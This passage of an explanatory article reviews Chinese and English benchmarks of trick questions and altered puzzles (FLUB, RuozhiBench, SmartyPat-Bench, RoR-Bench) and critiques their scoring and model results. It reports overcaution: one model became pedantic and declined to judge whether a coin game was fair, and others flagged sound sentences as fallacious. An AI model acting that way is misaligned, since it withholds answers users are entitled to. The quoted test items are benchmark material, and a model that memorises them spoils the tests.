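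That is good agreement for jokes, but the types still overlap. The senior annotators changed the annotations for 159 texts (19% of the set), mostly because they disagreed about the type, and many of those texts fitted several. The joke about water in disguise counts as a word game, but it could as easily be a reasoning error, since it treats the share of water in each body as a share of the population. The question about iron and cotton contains no factual error, and its correct answer is that they weigh the same.

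Each text also has one correct explanation and three wrong ones. For the correct one, two annotators each wrote an explanation independently, and a senior annotator picked the better one and edited it where necessary. Three annotators then each wrote three wrong explanations, trying to imitate the mistakes a language model would make, and a senior annotator kept the three most challenging of the nine.

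### Three tasks and their scores

Li and colleagues used this material for three tasks. In answer selection, a model picks the correct explanation out of the four. In type classification, it names the kind of trick. In the explanation task, it replies in its own words in up to three sentences. GPT-4 then grades the reply from 1 to 10 against the reference explanation.

The prompts for selection and classification include a warning that the text contains "some irrationality or humor". In the explanation task, the prompts for statements include the same warning, but those for questions only ask for a brief answer. These questions are the part of FLUB closest to ordinary use, because users don't usually warn a model about a trick. Unfortunately, the published explanation scores combine the results for questions and statements.

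The table gives results from early 2024 for six of the thirteen models, without step-by-step prompting. The classification column gives F1 scores, which balance how many of the texts a model assigns to a type belong there against how many of that type's texts it finds.

| | Selection (accuracy) | Classification (F1) | Explanation (GPT-4's grade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 79.38% | 12.31 | 8.95 |
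| ERNIE-Bot-4.0 (Baidu) | 75.66% | 11.84 | 7.73 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat (Alibaba) | 58.63% | 9.32 | 7.34 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50.48% | 3.09 | 6.23 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 38.49% | 8.00 | 5.39 |
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | 37.05% | 3.52 | 5.79 |
| Chance | 25.00% | 7.90 | – |
| People | 93.35% | 63.69 | – |

The human scores come from three people who had not worked on the dataset and received only a short introduction to the tasks. They scored 14 points higher than GPT-4-Turbo on the selection task. Part of that lead may come from the design, because the annotators wrote the wrong options to attract models, not people. But the prompt's warning makes the task easier. An option that takes the joke at face value is a poor description of "irrationality or humor", so a model can rule it out without having spotted the trap itself.

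FLUB has no control questions, so its scores can't show how often a model would find fault with a sensible text.

### Does failing to name the trick mean failing to see it?

On the classification task, six of the thirteen models scored below chance without step-by-step prompting. Li and colleagues conclude that models are very poor at recognizing types of fallacy, but the task also depends heavily on what the labels mean.

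GPT-4-Turbo often explained a joke correctly without identifying its type. *When LLMs Meet Cunning Questions*, the earlier version of the paper, reports classification scores as plain accuracies, and GPT-4-Turbo's was 15.37%. Since it picked the right explanation for 79% of the texts, it must have picked the right explanation and the wrong label for roughly six texts in ten. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier version's claim that a model must be able to name a joke's type before it can understand the joke.

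No model in that version reached 25% accuracy, although always answering "reasoning error" would have scored above 50%. The models must therefore have given other labels to most of the "reasoning error" texts. All the texts are jokes, so the models may have chosen labels such as "word game" or "lame joke", which are defensible for many of the texts. Li and colleagues suggest that the models did not accurately understand the type definitions.

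The human score of 63.69 is also low for a task that supposedly comes before understanding, given that the same people chose the right explanation 93% of the time. F1's treatment of rare types probably lowers the human score. The published chance score is consistent with an average that weights every type equally, which would make the five phonetic jokes count as much as the 445 reasoning errors.

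Still, people did about five times as well as the best model with the same labels, so the labels can't be arbitrary. The models evidently lacked Chinese internet users' shared sense of what to call each kind of joke. That gap in knowledge has little bearing on whether a model would be misled by a trick question.

The classification score also distorts FLUB's overall ranking, which uses the geometric mean of the three task scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo beat Qwen-7B-Chat on both selection and explanation but scored lower overall (9.91 against 11.84) because it was worse at classification. The separate task scores are more useful for readers interested in trick questions.

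### How good are the explanations and their grades?

The free-explanation task shows most directly whether a model was fooled. One post asks whether beginner swimmers who are afraid of choking can leave their heads on the shore before entering the water. ERNIE-Bot-4.0 replied that this is not standard training practice. GPT-4-Turbo suggested practising on the shore by dipping the head into the water. Neither model pointed out that a swimmer's head can't be separated from the body.

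Other examples show how much a grade depends on the reference explanation. Under Li and colleagues' guidelines, human graders score replies from 1, for missing the absurdity entirely, to 5, for matching the reference. The guidelines' first example of a 1 is a reply to a post asking whether crispy noodles, a snack eaten dry, can also be boiled. The model answered yes and explained how. According to the reference, they can't be boiled, because they would lose their crunch. The model did miss the joke, but it was graded against a reference that is false if taken literally, and its own answer is true.

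In another example, the question is whether Nezha, a three-headed figure from Chinese mythology, has been ill for ten years or thirty if he has had blood clots in all three heads for ten years. The model's response was that Nezha is fictional and the question unrealistic. It scored 2 because the reference answer accepts the story and gives ten years. A grader looking for pushback on a false premise might have given it a much better mark. The FLUB grade measures whether a model gets the intended joke, which isn't always the same as noticing a flaw in the question.

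To check GPT-4's grading, Li and colleagues also had three people grade five models' replies to 50 texts. They multiplied the human grades by two to compare them with GPT-4's.

| Model that wrote the replies | Rank correlation | GPT-4's grade | Human grade (doubled) | Difference in grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B-Chat | 0.74 | 6.44 | 5.42 | 1.02 |
| ERNIE-Bot-4.0 | 0.71 | 7.20 | 5.82 | 1.38 |
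| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | 0.63 | 5.84 | 4.42 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.57 | 8.60 | 7.12 | 1.48 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 0.42 | 7.82 | 5.74 | 2.08 |

The rank correlation between GPT-4 and the human graders was 0.69 overall, which Li and colleagues call high. A correlation of 1 means two graders put the replies in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. GPT-4 and the human graders both ranked GPT-4-Turbo first and Baichuan2-13B-Chat last, but their correlation on a single model's replies ranged from 0.74 for Yi-34B-Chat to 0.42 for Qwen-72B-Chat. GPT-4 also ranked Qwen-72B-Chat above ERNIE-Bot-4.0, while the human graders rated the two almost equally.

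GPT-4 graded every model more generously than people did, by about 1.5 points on average. Doubling the human grades can't explain this, since it makes the lowest possible human grade a 2, while GPT-4 could give a 1. The paper warns that GPT-4 may be biased when it grades GPT-4. In this small sample, it graded GPT-4-Turbo 1.48 points higher than people did, about the same as the average gap, so there is no sign of favouritism.

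### Thinking step by step

Li and colleagues also tried step-by-step prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. All thirteen models scored higher on classification with it, but none scored above 14.42. On the explanation task, nine models improved and four got worse. On selection, six improved and seven got worse. GPT-4-Turbo's selection score rose from 79.38% to 82.73%, while ERNIE-Bot-3.5's fell from 52.76% to 38.37%.

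Their explanation is that models below about 10 billion parameters are too weak to benefit, and that the jokes require a feel for language more than logic. The size pattern holds fairly well among the open models, whose sizes are public. The point about logic is harder to accept, since the benchmark's own labels classify more than half of the texts as reasoning errors.

The selection results may also be too unstable to need much explanation. In the earlier version of the paper, step-by-step prompting raised Yi-34B-Chat's accuracy from 47.96% to 61.15%, but in the final version only to 48.80%. When an estimate can move by 12 points between versions, a change of two or three points for a single model means little.

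Worked examples in the prompt helped more consistently. The five models Li and colleagues tested this way generally improved as the number of examples rose to five, though a single example sometimes made them worse.

### Newer models

Li and colleagues' project page has only the original results, so later progress has to be judged from related tests. In *Chumor 2.0*, He, He and colleagues (2025) built a larger set of joke explanations from the same forum, tested ten models on it with and without step-by-step prompting, and found that the jokes were still a significant challenge. A survey from the same year, *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), reports that the leading models scored only slightly above chance on the Chumor sets and that human explanations were far better. GPT-4-Turbo, by contrast, scored 79% on FLUB, where chance is 25%. The difference suggests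 that FLUB's multiple-choice format made the jokes look easier than they were.

Even those results are old as of late 2026, and the strongest current models would probably do much better on FLUB. Some of the improvement might come from familiarity with the jokes, since developers have trained models on Ruozhiba posts.

Models may be slower to improve on wordplay based on sound. *CIBuzzBench* (September 2026) tests how well recent models explain Chinese internet buzzwords in English, and puns on similar-sounding words were one of the two lowest-scoring categories. To explain such a pun, a model has to recover the original sound, as with the Captain America queue. FLUB has only five jokes of this type, so a model could fail on all of them and still score above 99% on the selection task.

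## RuozhiBench: the same forum in English, scored in two ways

RuozhiBench is a set of 677 trick questions in Chinese and English, taken from Ruozhiba, the humour forum that FLUB also drew on. Zhai and colleagues released it in February 2025. In its open-ended version, the model gets only the question, without the warning that most of FLUB's prompts contain. In a second version, the model chooses the better of two replies, and the highest-scoring models differ from those in the open-ended version.

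### From 86,000 posts to 677 questions

Zhai and colleagues started from 86,000 forum entries that an earlier project had compiled, and used text matching to pick out more than 8,000 questions. Three annotators with humanities backgrounds cut these to 820 by removing questions that depended heavily on Chinese culture or might have a harmful influence. They then dropped questions whose meaning or logic would change in translation, which left 677, about one in twelve of those first picked out.

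The last step changes the mix of jokes. More than a quarter of FLUB's texts are word games, and many of those don't work in English, so RuozhiBench has a larger share of questions about how the world works. A few puns remain, such as the question of whether eating only low-calorie food protects against drones with thermal imaging. That pun works in English because a calorie is also a unit of heat.

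Google Translate produced the first English version. Bilingual reviewers then compared it with the Chinese original and rewrote 319 questions, nearly half the set, to keep the meaning and the trap.

### The note on the flaw and the control question

Each question has a short note that explains what is wrong with it. GPT-4o drafted the notes and people checked and corrected them. The annotators wrote the 342 control questions themselves. One entry, paraphrased, looks like this:

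| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Trick question | I feel hot. Should I go running? Running faster makes more wind, so I'd cool down at once. |
| Note on the flaw | Running produces body heat, so you will probably feel hotter in spite of the wind. |
| Control question | I feel hot. Should I turn on the air conditioner? A lower temperature makes the wind faster, so I'd cool down at once. |
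| Categories | Commonsense misunderstanding; absurd imagination |

The control question isn't entirely sound. On many air conditioners the fan speed is a separate setting, so lowering the temperature doesn't necessarily make the wind faster. A model that pointed this out would be correcting a mistake in a question that is supposed to contain none.

Zhai and colleagues gave control questions to three models, and the replies got clearly higher ratings than replies to the trick questions. Part of that gap may come from the grading instructions, which require a complete and accurate answer for top marks on a control question but a full explanation of the flaw on a trick question. The paper doesn't report how often the models made false corrections.

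### Six overlapping categories

GPT-4o also proposed categories for each question, and annotators reviewed them. The last column of the table gives the average score, out of 100, of all tested models on the open-ended version.

| Category | Questions | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense misunderstanding | 526 | Can I put toothpaste on my teeth at bedtime and skip the brushing? | 44.5 |
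| Erroneous assumption | 471 | If I stick out a leg to trip a moving car, will it overturn? | 44.2 |
| Absurd imagination | 463 | If we sucked away all the clouds, would it be sunny forever? | 44.9 |
| Logical error | 142 | I pressed mute on my laptop. Why is the fan still loud? | 43.9 |
| Scientific misconception | 30 | Does low-calorie food hide me from thermal imaging? | 49.2 |
| Others | 17 | Why doesn't the iron in our blood rust? | 41.4 |

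The 1,649 labels average about 2.4 per question, probably largely because the prompt required GPT-4o to name the three closest categories for each question. Three labels per question would have made 2,031, and the total after human review is still about four-fifths of that.

Three of the categories each cover more than two-thirds of the questions, so they overlap heavily. Unsurprisingly, the average scores for the four largest categories are within about one point of each other. Models score higher on science, but that score is based on only 30 questions, and the lead almost disappears in the two-choice version. It is therefore weak evidence for Zhai and colleagues' view that models cope better with specialised knowledge than with abstract ideas. Some of the category assignments are also hard to defend. For example, the question about blood is in "others", although the mistake is about chemistry.

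Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*, object that commonsense misunderstandings and erroneous assumptions could also count as logical errors, which leaves annotators and models unsure which label to use. The label counts support this complaint, but merging the three labels would lose a useful distinction between a wrong fact, as in the toothpaste question, and a bad inference, as in the laptop question.

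### SmartyPat-Bench: fourteen types instead of six

Xu and colleagues also thought that translation weakened the jokes, so they used an English-language counterpart to Ruozhiba: r/ShittyAskScience, a section of Reddit for deliberately bad science questions. They extracted 251,052 posts, filtered out offensive ones by keyword and took the 2,500 with the most upvotes. Two annotators read these and kept 502, which became SmartyPat-Bench. Two of the researchers independently labelled each post with one or more of fourteen types and settled their disagreements by discussion. They estimated that the screening, labelling and rewriting took about 63 person-hours.

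The examples below are shortened.

| Type | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | 218 | How did Edison get the idea for the lightbulb with no lightbulb to appear over his head? |
| Equivocation | 189 | If smoking is so bad for you, how come it cures salmon? |
| False analogy | 88 | Coconuts have hair and produce milk. Why aren't they mammals? |
| Nominal fallacy (taking a figure of speech literally) | 38 | How can the world not revolve around me if I'm my dad's sun? |
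| Contextomy (quoting out of context) | 32 | I have to hold my breath in tunnels, and traffic has stopped in this one. What now? |
| False cause | 11 | I feel great on alcohol and terrible on water the next day. Why is water so bad for me? |
| Accident (applying a rule too rigidly) | 8 | If E=MC², why isn't "elephant" spelled with MC² for each E? |
| Improper distribution or addition | 7 | Can I brush my teeth once a week for 28 minutes? |
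| Begging the question | 7 | If people hate spoilers, why did Snape kill Dumbledore? |
| Inverse error | 6 | Will I gain weight if I pedal my exercise bike backwards? |
| Wrong direction | 6 | Why do meteors always land in craters? |
| False dilemma | 5 | Where can I buy the toothpaste that only one dentist in five recommends? |
| Fallacy of composition | 3 | If seat belts are so safe, why not make cars out of them? |
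| Improper transposition | 3 | If a picture is worth a thousand words, what is a picture of one word worth? |

These 621 labels come to about 1.2 per post, so the types overlap much less than the six in RuozhiBench. But some types are hard to recognise in the examples given for them. The Snape question is funny because it is itself a spoiler, and a circular argument is hard to find in it. The toothpaste question doesn't obviously present a false choice between two options. The paper gives no figure for how well the two labellers agreed on the posts.

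No standard list of fallacies exists to settle such disputes. LoFa, by Shen and colleagues, uses ten types, including hasty generalisation and slippery slope, neither of which is among these fourteen.

The first three types account for 80% of the labels, and several others have too few posts to support any conclusion about models. Xu and colleagues therefore generated more examples with Prolog, a programming language for logic. For the fallacy of composition, their method works as follows:

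1. They write the fallacy as a rule: a part has some property, the part belongs to a whole, and the whole lacks the property. A chimney can survive a fire and belongs to a building, but the building can't survive the fire.
2. Claude 3.7 supplies new facts in the same form.
3. Prolog keeps the combinations that satisfy the rule.
4. A language model turns each combination into a sentence that draws the false conclusion.

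They did this for eleven types, with twenty sentences each. GPT-4o rated how well each sentence fitted its type, from 0 to 3. The composition sentences averaged 3.00, compared with 1.97 for sentences that Claude wrote without the rule. Prolog checks only the pattern, not whether the facts that Claude supplies are true.

The generated sentences also seem easier than the posts. GPT-4o named the intended type for 87% of them, averaged over the eleven types, but for only 41% of the posts. Xu and colleagues see this as evidence that the generated sentences show their fallacies more clearly. It also suggests they are less subtle, which is a drawback in a test of whether models notice a trick.

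To test whether models could tell fallacies from sound statements, RuozhiBench mixed the 502 posts with 502 ordinary sentences from the web, matched for length. The nine tested models caught almost all the fallacies but often objected to sound sentences. Claude 3.7, for instance, wrongly identified a fallacy in the advice that beginners should start with a flat board.

DeepSeek-V3 did best, with an F1 score of 0.934, and Claude 3.7 scored 0.863 with its reasoning mode on. A model that called every sentence fallacious would still score 0.667. If both models caught every fallacy, DeepSeek-V3 would have wrongly flagged about 14% of the sound sentences and Claude about 32%.

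Xu and colleagues blame overanalysis and conclude that reasoning models are no better than others at spotting fallacies, but their results are mixed. DeepSeek-V3 beat its reasoning counterpart, R1, by about eight points, but Claude 3.7 scored only one point lower with its reasoning mode on, and OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o. The prompt may also have encouraged false alarms, because it describes the input as "sentences with logical errors" before asking whether there is an error, although half of the sentences have none.

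Models also gave far more labels than people did. On the posts, o3-mini assigned 1,139 labels and Claude 3.7 in reasoning mode 1,836, against the annotators' 621. The scoring rule penalises this. A correct label in position *i* of a model's list earns 1/*i* points and a wrong one loses 1/*i*. A model that puts the only correct label first and adds three wrong ones gets

1 − 1/2 − 1/3 − 1/4 ≈ −0.08,

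which is less than it would get for giving no labels at all. On this measure o3-mini came first and every model had a negative total. The ranking depends heavily on how many labels a model lists, so it is a poor guide to how well models understand the jokes.

### Three judges, three winners

Three model judges produce RuozhiBench's main score, which doesn't depend on categories. They see the note on the question's flaw and rate each reply from 0 to 4. A reply gets 0 if it answers as though the question were sound and 1 if it mentions a flaw without explaining it. It gets 2 for a partial explanation of the flaw, 3 for a mostly complete one and 4 for a full one. Zhai and colleagues average the ratings and convert them to a scale of 0 to 100.

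The table shows what each judge gave to some of the tested models, all of which date from 2024 or earlier.

| Model that wrote the replies | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 38.4 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 62.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 38.5 | 56.5 | 81.9 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.5 | 65.3 | 79.5 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 27.6 | 52.8 | 82.9 | 54.4 |
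| Claude 3 Sonnet | 15.0 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.1 | 6.4 | 27.7 | 12.7 |
| All listed models | 21.0 | 41.3 | 71.2 | 44.5 |

As judges, Claude ranked Mixtral first by a small margin, GPT-4o ranked Llama 3.1 70B first, and Llama ranked Claude 3 Haiku first. None of them ranked a model from its own family first, so favouritism is not an obvious problem here.

The difference in severity is much larger. Llama's ratings were on average two points above Claude's on the five-step scale. Even their average ratings for each question differed by at least two points on half of the questions. They also disagreed about which questions models handled well. The correlation between their averages was 0.43, compared with 0.73 for Claude and GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o and Llama. The project page by Zhai and colleagues describes the correlation between judges as high, which overstates it for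 Claude and Llama.

The judges' severity matters a great deal for any claim about how good the models are. The best model would have scored 39 with Claude as the only judge and 87 with Llama. Severity has little effect on comparisons between models, because the same three judges score every model.

The paper also finds that larger models did better within each family, which is broadly true but has exceptions. Qwen2.5-32B scored three points higher than Qwen2.5-72B. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, beat Claude 3 Sonnet by 22 points, and all three judges scored Haiku higher.

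### Choosing between two replies

Zhai and colleagues built the two-choice version because the judges disagreed, sometimes missed the trick and were expensive to run. For each question, they randomly picked two replies from the open-ended test whose average ratings differed by more than two points. If no such pair existed, they used the highest-rated and lowest-rated replies. The higher-rated reply became the "good" answer.

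Models often favour an option because of its position, so RuozhiBench presents every pair to each model twice, once in each order. Qwen2.5-0.5B chose the first option every time, which gave it 100% when the good reply came first and 0% when it came second. Twelve of the sixteen models did better with the good reply first, and for GPT-4o the difference was nine points.

A model that guesses will be right half the time, so the researchers rescale the average accuracy *x* to make guessing worth 0 and perfection worth 100%:

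score = 2(*x* − 0.5).

Llama 3.1 70B was right 81.86% of the time when the good reply came first and 75.04% when it came second. The average is 78.45%, which rescales to 2 × (0.7845 − 0.5) = 0.5690, or 56.90%.

The rescaled score is also the lowest possible share of pairs on which a model chose correctly in both orders. Llama was wrong on 18.14% of the pairs in one order and 24.96% in the other. If those were all different pairs, it was right both times on the remaining 56.90%. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, that share would be about 75%.

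| Model | Good reply first | Good reply second | Average | Rescaled | Open-ended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.86% | 75.04% | 78.45% | 56.90 | 57.78 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 81.22% | 71.89% | 76.56% | 53.12 | 54.43 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.11% | 74.70% | 74.91% | 49.82 | 54.74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73.41% | 67.36% | 70.38% | 40.77 | 62.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 67.21% | 67.36% | 67.28% | 34.56 | 40.05 |
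| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.00% | 0.00% | 50.00% | 0.00 | 12.70 |

Some results are less reliable because models didn't always follow the required answer format. Qwen2.5-7B followed it only 54% of the time, yet its average accuracy is 71%, so RuozhiBench can't have counted all the badly formatted answers as wrong. If it left those answers out, the 71% covers only about half of the test.

### How the best model came ninth

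Claude 3 Haiku led the open-ended test but came ninth of sixteen in the two-choice version. Zhai and colleagues still report a correlation of 0.909 between the two sets of scores, because the models vary so much in ability. Three models did no better than chance in the two-choice version and were also the bottom three in the open-ended one, which is enough to produce a strong correlation. Without those three, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.75. Among the seven best models in the open-ended test, it is about −0.4, largely because of Haiku. The two formats therefore rank the strongest models differently, although they identify the same weak ones.

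Haiku may have fallen because writing a good objection differs from recognising one. It may also object more readily than other models, which would help in the open-ended test, where every question is flawed, but not in a choice between two replies that may both object. Measuring how often each model wrongly objects to the control questions would help to test the second explanation.

The answer key may also affect the scores. It comes from the judges' ratings, so a model does well if it picks the replies the judges rated higher. The top two models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, are earlier versions of two of the three judges. They might lead because they rate explanations much as those judges do, but they might equally be the most capable models in the group. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet are related to the third judge but got no such benefit.

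The two-choice format thus uses no judges in the final scoring, but their earlier mistakes remain in the answer key. If their ratings put the wrong reply first in 5% of the pairs, a model that always chose the better reply would be marked right 95% of the time and score 90 after rescaling. The key is least reliable for pairs with small differences in rating. If every model missed the trick in a question, the "good" reply is only the least bad one. The paper describes no human check of the key.

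### The headline: 62% against more than 90%

The abstract gives the best model's accuracy as 62%, compared with more than 90% for humans, but the 62% is Haiku's average rating, equivalent to about 2.5 out of 4. It doesn't mean that Haiku caught the trick in 62% of the questions. Haiku could have given a middling explanation nearly every time, or a full one for some questions and none for the rest.

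The published tables confirm this. GPT-4o gave Haiku 61.76% on the 17 questions labelled "others", which is 42 out of 68 points, with up to four points per question. The figure can't be a percentage of correct answers, because ten out of 17 would be 58.82% and eleven would be 64.71%.

Zhai and colleagues don't explain where the human figure comes from. They mention a "human upper bound" and the use of human judgments as a reference, but they describe no test in which people answered the questions, and they give no number of participants or grading method. FLUB's human participants chose the right explanation 93% of the time, but that was a multiple-choice test on other texts in Chinese. People would probably do well on RuozhiBench, since most of the flaws are obvious to an adult, but it is unclear whether their replies would average more than 90 under these judges. Someone who answered "No,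 running makes you hotter" would have seen the trick, but a strict judge might still give them only 2 or 3 points for such a short explanation.

The paper also refers to 17 models throughout, but its list of tested models and its results tables contain 16. One model's results may be missing, though this doesn't affect the other scores.

### What newer models would score

The project page by Zhai and colleagues has no results for newer models. The models originally tested are from 2024 or earlier and had no reasoning mode, so their scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

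*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025), another logic test, gives some idea of how much models have improved. It uses Japanese syllogisms that conflict with what people believe. The same version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Zhai and her co-authors tested got 20.3% right, while GPT-5-mini, released in 2025, got 99.7%. The comparison is loose, because following an argument to an unbelievable conclusion is a different skill from noticing a silly question. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than Sonnet, got only 7.2%, which suggests that a habit of rejecting unbelievable conclusions may explain some of the older models' failures.

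The strongest current models would very likely beat Haiku's 62, but by how much would depend on the judges. Llama 3.3 gave Haiku 87, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings leave room to gain more than 60 points.

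## RoR-Bench and related sets: familiar puzzles with one condition changed

A familiar puzzle with one condition changed, such as the river crossing with a bigger boat, can show whether a model works out the answer or repeats the memorized solution to the original.

In another such puzzle, two cars leave cities 300 km apart at the same time and drive towards each other, one at 60 km/h and the other at 70 km/h. The gap closes at 130 km/h, so they meet after 300 ÷ 130 = 30/13 hours, or about 2 hours 18 minutes. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet. A model that still divides the distance by the sum of the speeds has solved the original puzzle.

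This pair comes from RoR-Bench, a set of 215 puzzles in Chinese, each paired with an altered version. Yan, Xu and colleagues built the set at ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, and introduced it in *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025). In Chinese, the two versions of the car puzzle differ by a single character.

### Three rules for altering a puzzle

Seventeen annotators collected simple puzzles, mostly from brain-teaser blogs and children's puzzle collections, and then altered them under three rules:

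1. The altered puzzle must need a completely different solution. Replacing 30 km/h with 60 km/h is not enough, because models cope well with new numbers.
2. It must have only one reasonable answer.
3. Its wording must stay as close as possible to the original.

At least one of six moderators checked each pair. As an example of what the second rule excludes, Yan and colleagues describe a running race in space, where nobody could hear the starting gun. People can't normally run in space, so a reader has to imagine a setting. The runners wouldn't hear the gun in a vacuum but would hear it inside a space station, so a grader couldn't fairly mark either answer wrong.

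Another pair of problems follows the rules better. The original asks how long a boat takes to return after sailing downstream for 8 hours, given that it does 15 km/h in still water and the current runs at 3 km/h. The boat covers 18 × 8 = 144 km and comes back at 12 km/h, which takes 12 hours. In the altered version, the boat drifts downstream instead, so it covers only 3 × 8 = 24 km and returns in 2 hours. OpenAI's o1 answered 12 hours to both.

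At least one altered puzzle breaks the second rule. Four people who need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to swim across a river share one swimming ring, which carries at most two. In the original, the task is to get them all across within 17 minutes, with somebody bringing the ring back each time. In the altered version, three of them can swim without the ring, so everyone can cross in 10 minutes. But the limit is still 17 minutes, so the old solution is slower than necessary but still valid. Yan and colleagues nonetheless say that o1 was "tricked" into giving it.

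RoR-Bench has 158 text pairs and 57 image pairs. About half of the text puzzles are mathematical, and the rest involve deduction, planning, common sense or simple games. Thirty-two of the altered text puzzles, such as finding the odd ball with an inaccurate balance, have no solution.

### What models of early 2025 did

Yan and colleagues ran each text puzzle five times on each model. GPT-4o marked the replies right or wrong against a stored answer and was firmly instructed not to question that answer. Without those instructions, it tended to object to the altered puzzle, but the instructions also prevent it from catching errors in the answer key. The paper gives the meeting time of the two cars as 30/12 hours, when the correct answer is 30/13. If the answer key contains the same error, GPT-4o would have had to mark correct replies wrong.

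The table shows the percentage of correct replies for some of the models. For the third column, Yan and colleagues added an instruction to take the wording literally.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, told to read literally | Altered puzzles with no solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.46 | 22.66 | 26.33 | 3.13 |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.08 | 29.87 | 41.01 | 13.75 |
| OpenAI o3-mini (high) | 85.95 | 24.94 | 31.01 | 6.25 |
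| GPT-4.5 | 80.89 | 26.59 | 37.22 | 13.13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.34 | 26.83 | 35.44 | 10.63 |
| GPT-4o | 72.91 | 21.26 | 27.85 | 5.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.31 | 13.16 | 13.54 | 6.88 |
| Average of all 25 set-ups | 72.9 | 20.9 | 25.7 | 6.8 |

The average score was 52 points lower on the altered puzzles than on the originals. Models that did better on the originals also tended to do better on the altered puzzles, but none reached 30% on the altered set. Reasoning mode made little difference there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.06% with it and 26.83% without it, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 23.80% with it and 21.39% without it.

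Puzzles with no solution were the hardest. DeepSeek-R1 recognised that they were unsolvable in only five of 160 attempts and usually made up a solution in the rest. *AbstentionBench* examines on a larger scale how reasoning affects models' responses to unanswerable questions.

These puzzles don't explain the whole drop, because they make up only a fifth of the altered text set. The published figures imply that R1 scored about 28% and o1 about 34% on the other 126, which do have solutions.

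One possible cause is that models recognise the source of a puzzle. In the image pairs, which use optical illusions and similar pictures, this seems to have helped on the originals and hurt on the altered versions. GPT-4.5 fell from 91% to 18%, while Amazon's Nova Pro fell only from 60% to 52%. Yan and colleagues read the replies and found that OpenAI's models often named the famous illusion, whereas Claude models usually didn't.

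### Are the models just correcting a typing error?

The main objection to RoR-Bench is that a model may reasonably treat the changed condition as a mistake. Someone who asks when two cars will meet presumably expects them to meet. If a single character in the text implies that they won't, it is plausibly a typo, and a helpful assistant might answer the question the user probably meant.

Yan and colleagues tested whether models were correcting the changed conditions as if they were typing errors. Before each puzzle, they added an instruction saying that the problem was guaranteed to be correct and that the model should follow its literal meaning. The average drop shrank only from 52 to 47 points, so they concluded that such corrections could not explain the result.

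The 47-point gap compares scores on altered puzzles with the instruction to scores on originals without it. With the instruction on both, the gap is about 44 points, but part of that improvement comes from worse results on the originals. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the originals fell from 82% to 44% because the model became pedantic. For example, it refused to say whether a coin game was fair because the puzzle didn't define "fair".

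The instruction's guarantee that the problem is correct is also a flaw, because it may suggest that the problem has a solution and discourage a model from declaring it unsolvable. Even so, scores on the unsolvable puzzles rose by about 7 points on average, and o1's rose from 13.75% to 26.88%. The benefit of asking for a literal reading evidently outweighed any harm from the guarantee, but scores might have risen further without the guarantee.

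The 126 solvable puzzles are a fairer test, since the guarantee of no mistakes is true for them. By calculation from the published scores, the instruction raised o1's score on these from about 34% to about 45%. Some of its errors without the instruction may therefore have been attempts to correct the user, but even with the instruction it got more than half of these puzzles wrong.

In another test, Yan and colleagues gave each model the original puzzle and its solution as an example, then asked the altered one. A user who has just supplied the original is unlikely to have meant to ask it again. The example raised scores by only 5 points on average across nine leading models, or by 12.5 with the instruction added. The best result was o1's 49%.

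The boat puzzle provides evidence on both sides. The summary of o1's reasoning that OpenAI displayed doesn't mention drifting or a suspected mistake and goes straight to the usual calculation, which looks more like an oversight than a correction. But o1 did notice the change when the puzzle used both "floating" and "drifting". Perhaps it had treated one odd word as loose writing, or perhaps two odd words are harder to miss.

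Even if the change looks like a typing error, the model should mention it. A good reply to the car puzzle would be that the cars never meet as described, but would meet after 2 hours 18 minutes if they drove towards each other. A model that answers the original question without comment gives a wrong answer to anyone who meant what they wrote.

### Misguided Attention: a public collection

*Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), an earlier collection by a programmer, contains several dozen altered riddles and thought experiments, many suggested by other people online. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley is heading for five dead people, and a lever would send it towards one living person. A model that gives the usual argument for sacrificing one person to save five is wrong because pulling the lever would save nobody.

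cpldcpu compares such failures to the Einstellung effect, in which people apply a practised method to a problem that no longer needs it. Many of the riddles are easier than the originals. One repeats the whole story of the farmer, the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, but asks only how to get the goat across. The farmer can simply take the goat, yet every model tested at the time gave the full series of crossings.

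Other riddles become impossible. In the usual bridge puzzle, four people who need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes share a torch on a bridge that holds two, and they can all cross in 17 minutes. The collection changes the 2 to a 3 but keeps the 17-minute limit, although the fastest crossing now takes 20 minutes. RoR-Bench's first rule discourages changes that affect only a number, but this one also makes the puzzle unsolvable.

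Unlike RoR-Bench, the collection has no moderators, and some of its labels are wrong. One riddle labelled "easy" involves knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A calls B a knave, B calls A a liar, and the solver must say which is which. Either could be the knight, so the puzzle has no single answer.

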